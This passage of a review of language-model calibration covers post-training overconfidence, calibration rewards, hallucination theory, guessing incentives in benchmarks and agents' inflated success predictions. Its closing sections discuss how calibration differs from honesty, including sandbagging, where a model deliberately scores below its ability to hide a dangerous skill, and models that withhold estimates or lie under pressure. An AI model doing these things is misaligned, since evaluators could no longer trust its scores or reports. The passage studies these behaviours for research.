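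Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. With Llama3-8B, this reduced ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary RLHF. The method needs no answer key, but without one it ties confidence to the responses people prefer, which are not always correct.

The problem persists in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On MMLU, the average ECE of their answer probabilities rose from about 6% in the base models to 22% in the chat assistants. Post-training itself accounted for 13.1 points of the 15.8-point increase, and the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from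 the assistant's, accounted for the other 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by nearly 5 points. The increase in ECE ranged from about 5 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 36 in the smallest Gemma.

The chat template also lets researchers test whether an assistant is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in one presented as the user's. This test is impossible with a plain base model, which has no explicit way to tell its own words from someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each assistant a question and an answer, placing the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Assistants were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), the probability that a model gives to an answer being true, 18 points for stated percentages, and 27 points for phrases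 such as "somewhat high", which the researchers converted to numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, by 8 to 22 points.

This is a bias towards any answer that the conversation attributes to the model. The researchers presented all four options of each question in turn, so most of the answers attributed to the assistant were wrong, and many were ones it would not have given. Its confidences in the four options should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's own, depending on how the researchers asked, and to between 135% and 243% when the answers appeared as the user's.

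A simple way to counter the bias is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model about it. This lowered the ECE of P(True) by 9.8 points on average, but left it roughly twice as high as the base models'. It lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 17.9 points, to near the base models' level, which was still high at about 39%.

### Is stated confidence better than the model's probabilities?

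In these tests stated confidence did much worse than P(True). Across the six chat assistants, ECE averaged about 29% for P(True), 50% for phrases and 61% for percentages. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had come to a different conclusion. They found that after RLHF, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 usually stated confidence that was better calibrated than their probabilities. Their results for GPT-3.5 on three sets of open questions show how much depends on the way of asking:

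| Measure of confidence (GPT-3.5) | ECE, trivia | ECE, science exams | ECE, common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, from 10 samples | 14.0% | 25.6% | 45.1% |
| P(True), from samples | 16.4% | 31.2% | 47.0% |
| Percentage stated with the answer | 6.8% | 23.4% | 38.9% |
| Percentages stated with four guesses | 5.4% | 6.5% | 20.3% |
| Percentage stated in a later turn | 13.1% | 34.0% | 43.1% |

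The two studies differ most in which answers they asked the model to rate. Tian and colleagues asked for its confidence in its preferred answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for its confidence in every option, three-quarters of which were wrong. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer. If 80% of its preferred answers are right, its ECE on those is 10%, but across all four options of each question it is 65%. Asking about every option penalises indiscriminate confidence much more heavily.

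The studies also measured probability differently. The companies didn't always reveal token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples per question, and they tested P(True) only on GPT-3.5. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read P(True) directly from their open models.

The timing of the question may also matter. Stated confidence did best in the table when GPT-3.5 gave four guesses and a probability for each in a single response. When Tian and colleagues asked about a single answer in a later turn, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, most of the advantage disappeared, and on the science questions stated confidence was worse than either kind of probability. Tian and colleagues' result therefore supports asking a model for several candidate answers with probabilities more strongly than it supports trusting a model's stated confidence in an answer it has just given.

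### Rewarding accurate confidence

Researchers can also train models to state accurate confidence in the first place. The usual training for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, and so treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to include the Brier score. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

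R = c − (q − c)².

If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), as before, so the expected reward is

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of success, which earns it p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, with honest reports, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

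Both terms of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Some proper scoring rules also fail as replacements for the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, and honestly reported that confidence, would receive 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, while a model that gave a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with bounded scoring rules, but the logarithmic score is unbounded.

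They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
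| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only to answer correctly got 63% of its HotpotQA answers right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5, the same scores it would have had by claiming 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was lower than the base model's, but its accuracy had risen by 23 points and its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and improved discrimination (AUROC), but gave up about one point of accuracy. On the other question sets, it halved the base model's error but left an ECE of 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still high. The RLCR model could also give high confidence to several answers that contradicted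 one another.

The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the model rewarded for right answers alone, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the instruction.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used an algebraically identical reward on factual questions and reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly. They also examined the model's internal activity as it stated its confidence. Before training, the model stated high confidence in both right and wrong answers. Training lowered its stated confidence in many of the wrong answers but left its internal representations largely unchanged. They conclude that the pretrained model already contained a weak signal of its own reliability and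 that training taught it to express that signal. This fits the evidence from temperature scaling, where the information also survived the damage to calibration.

### Why high confidence persists

A model trained with calibration rewards can learn only about the confidence levels it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to maths problems from three reasoning models before any training with calibration rewards. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, and high confidence was common on wrong answers too. In reinforcement learning, the model states a confidence, receives a reward and becomes more or less likely to state that confidence again. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from any value is at most proportional to how often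 the model already states it. A model that almost never says 20% therefore learns very slowly to say it, even when 20% would earn the highest reward.

In an experiment with RLCR on Qwen3-8B, average ECE on maths benchmarks fell from 34.4% to 14.5%, but the model's confidence still varied only weakly with difficulty. Its pass rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, yet its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

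Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model by imitation before reinforcement learning to get it used to stating a wide range of confidence levels.

1. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of two numbers: the share of all 50 answers that were right, and 1 or 0 for whether this one was. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one.
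2. The researchers choose equal numbers of answers at each target level. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
3. The model learns to state the target confidence on all the chosen answers, but it learns the reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't copy mistakes.

Adding this stage before RLCR reduced ECE on the maths benchmarks further, from 14.5% to 8.6%, and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. The correlation between a benchmark's accuracy and the model's mean confidence on it rose from 0.77 to 0.96, so confidence followed difficulty more closely. Four other methods of training for stated confidence also improved on both ECE and AUROC. The gains extended to general reasoning and factual questions, which were not part of the training, but ECE there was still 18.2%, down from 31.2%.

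## Does good calibration show that a model is reliable or honest?

Good calibration is weak evidence that a model is reliable and even weaker evidence that it is honest. A base model can closely match the statistics of its training text and still generate falsehoods at a predictable rate. An assistant can state perfectly calibrated confidence while withholding what it knows about individual answers. Poor calibration is easier to interpret. For example, coding agents have predicted success far more often than they achieved it, so their predictions can't replace checking their work.

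### Why calibrated base models produce falsehoods

Training text contains many facts that no rule could predict, such as people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated base model must get some of these facts wrong, even if its training text contains no errors. Their definition of calibration compares how often a model generates a piece of information with how often that information occurs in the kind of text the model learned from. It does not refer to the model's confidence in its answers.

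The proof depends on facts that appear only once in training. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then about 20% of new birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave, according to a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model reproduces this proportion, so it gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It has to guess at these, and only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. This holds even if the model has memorized every birthday that appeared once, because the proof uses those birthdays only to estimate how many others are missing.

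Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples that give the only answer to their question in the training data, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ is the model's miscalibration in the special sense. For birthdays, with s = 0.2, W = 364 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

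These falsehoods are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never be wrong, but it would be badly calibrated in the special sense, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. It could still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, by giving 100% confidence to answers that are always right. The theorem therefore doesn't require a trade-off between true answers and accurate confidence. Kalai and Vempala illustrate such a trade-off with GPT-4's loss of calibration in post-training, but they note that OpenAI's diagrams cover multiple-choice questions, not the kind of calibration in their theorem.

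The theorem also leaves many familiar errors unexplained. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent titles of research articles, because real titles usually appear many times in indexes and on their authors' web pages. These errors need other explanations, such as a model too limited for the task or mistakes in the training text.

### Why tests reward guessing

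Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

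A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. If a wrong answer costs k points, and an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p − k(1 − p).

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test must therefore set k/(1 + k) = t, which gives

k = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

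If wrong answers carried no penalty, Model B from the first section would score 700 points by answering all 1,000 questions, and only 570 by answering just the 600 on which it has 95% confidence. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, it would score −200 by answering everything and 480 by answering only those 600. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated in every case, so calibration doesn't determine whether a model guesses.

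Kalai and colleagues propose that established benchmarks state in their instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. A single model could then adjust to each benchmark's threshold and be the best at all of them. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. Its main index penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one and does not penalize refusals, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In September 2026, the rate was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the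 newer GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate.

These figures measure how often models guess instead of abstaining, not how well calibrated they are. A model that answered every question would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even if it accurately gave its guesses a confidence of 10%, while a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

### Agents that predict their own success

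Guessing can do more harm when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools before anyone checks the result. Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 software problems, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every call. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a problem. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. AUROC rose significantly between the first step and the end of the work for only four of the ten models, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

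In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts for short coding tasks. A model gained $1 for each accepted contract it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Models saw the results of their earlier contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

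Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models each attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, after an ordinary review of the finished code, or after a review with instructions to look for bugs. The table shows how many percentage points the average estimate was above the actual success rate, with AUROC in brackets.

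| Model | Tasks solved | Before the attempt | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 (0.62) | +39 (0.58) | +26 (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 (0.53) | +55 (0.51) | +40 (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 (0.64) | +34 (0.55) | +20 (0.64) |

After an ordinary review, Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but its actual success rate was 22%. When it looked for bugs instead, the gap fell from 55 points to 40. A preference for its own work can't explain the overconfidence, since in a smaller test Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after an ordinary review, perhaps because plausible-looking code made the reviewing model more confident. With only 100 tasks, though, these differences could be due to chance.

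Lower estimates were not always better informed. Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for code that failed (12 points) and code that worked (11 points). A simple statistical correction of its ordinary estimates did much better, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed code and 5 for working code, and Claude's by 16 and 8. This suggests that the search found some real faults, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

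Claude's estimates during the work show that calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, as it became more doubtful about successes and failures alike. Over the same period, its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, barely better than chance.

Both studies tested models older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable, so the size of the gaps may since have changed.

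### The case for calibration as a part of honesty

An honest model reports what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues regarded self-knowledge as a precondition for honesty, because a model must be able to tell what it knows before it can report it faithfully. On this view, calibration research is an early step toward making models honest.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that training improves what developers measure, so calibration will keep deteriorating until developers measure it. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They want every benchmark score to be reported with a calibration score, which most benchmarks already make possible.

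Part of their case is about discrimination rather than calibration. They compare two models that are each right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. ECE alone could not identify that model, just as it could not distinguish model B from model A.

### How calibration and honesty come apart

A calibrated model can still conceal information. A model could have model B's probability estimates internally but state 70% for every answer. Its calibration would be perfect, yet users would have no warning that 400 of its answers are more likely wrong than right. Its Brier score would be 0.21 instead of 0.116, but model A, which has no better estimates to report, also scores 0.21. None of these measures can show whether a model is withholding better estimates or doesn't have them.

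A model could also lie about a few answers with little effect on its calibration score. Suppose model B knows that ten of its low-confidence answers are wrong, but states 95% confidence in them instead of 32.5%. Its ECE would rise from zero to only 0.013, even if those ten answers were the ones that mattered most.

A sincere model can also be miscalibrated. Dawid's forecaster believes every forecast it makes, whatever its record. In the contract experiment, models acted on their inflated estimates, which is some evidence, though not proof, that the estimates were sincere. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence a model reports may differ from whatever guides its decisions.

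Researchers can correct a model's calibration without making the model more candid. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling, a correction with two fitted numbers, to the confidence that Llama-3.2-3B stated on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.008, but the correction did not change the model, which would have kept stating the same inflated numbers.

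Measuring calibration also requires known correct answers, which many questions about honesty lack. A model might state 95% confidence that it would never try to avoid being shut down. Researchers can score its predictions about behaviour they can test, but not about situations they can't stage or aims that haven't yet affected its behaviour. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that even ordinary open-ended writing has no agreed standard of correctness.

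Better self-knowledge could help a dishonest model. Barkan and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill. To hit a chosen score, it has to predict which questions it would get right. An overconfident model would score below its target, and evaluators might notice.

### More direct tests

Researchers can look for withheld knowledge by comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) makes this comparison for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

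1. Each model answered every question 50 times, which gave its actual success rate.
2. A probe learned to predict this rate from the model's activity before it answered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the probe's output and the actual rate was 0.80.
3. A second probe learned to predict the confidence that the model would state. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical).
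4. The researchers then altered the model's activity along a pattern linked to stated confidence, by a different amount for each question, so that the stated number would match the first probe's estimate.

On maths questions, this reduced ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% in Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% in Qwen. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to express it.

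The experiment shows that the models' activity contains information missing from their stated confidence. It is less clear whether the models believe something other than what they state. The researchers trained the first probe on the models' success rates, and it may have learned to detect signs of difficulty that the models never use to judge themselves. The last step makes a model state the probe's estimate, so calibration would improve whether or not the model believed the new number.

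Zhao and colleagues traced the source of stated confidence in two models of 3 billion parameters. They took wrong answers that the models had given with high confidence and replaced them with the right answers in the conversation. In the cases where confidence then fell sharply, they found that a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, drove the high confidence. In Qwen2.5-3B, they also replaced the original answer with a different but plausible wrong one. Confidence fell almost as much, and the same ten components ranked highest. These components seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model has given, whether or not it is correct.

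That looks more like a built-in bias than a lie. But it may not be the whole mechanism, because Zhao and colleagues selected cases where the right answer lowered confidence. In cases where the right answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were all different.

Weakening the identified components in Llama-3.2-3B reduced ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.020. A slightly gentler intervention left ECE higher, at 0.063, but gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), so the best-calibrated setting did not have the most informative confidence.

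MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, tests honesty separately from accuracy. A model first answers neutral questions, which establish what it believes, and then gets a prompt that gives it a reason to say something else, such as a role as a company's publicist. If the model contradicts its earlier answers, that counts as a lie. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake counts as inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

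This method can detect a model that changes its account under pressure, which no calibration score can. But it assumes the neutral answers are sincere, so a model that gave the same false answer in both settings would pass.
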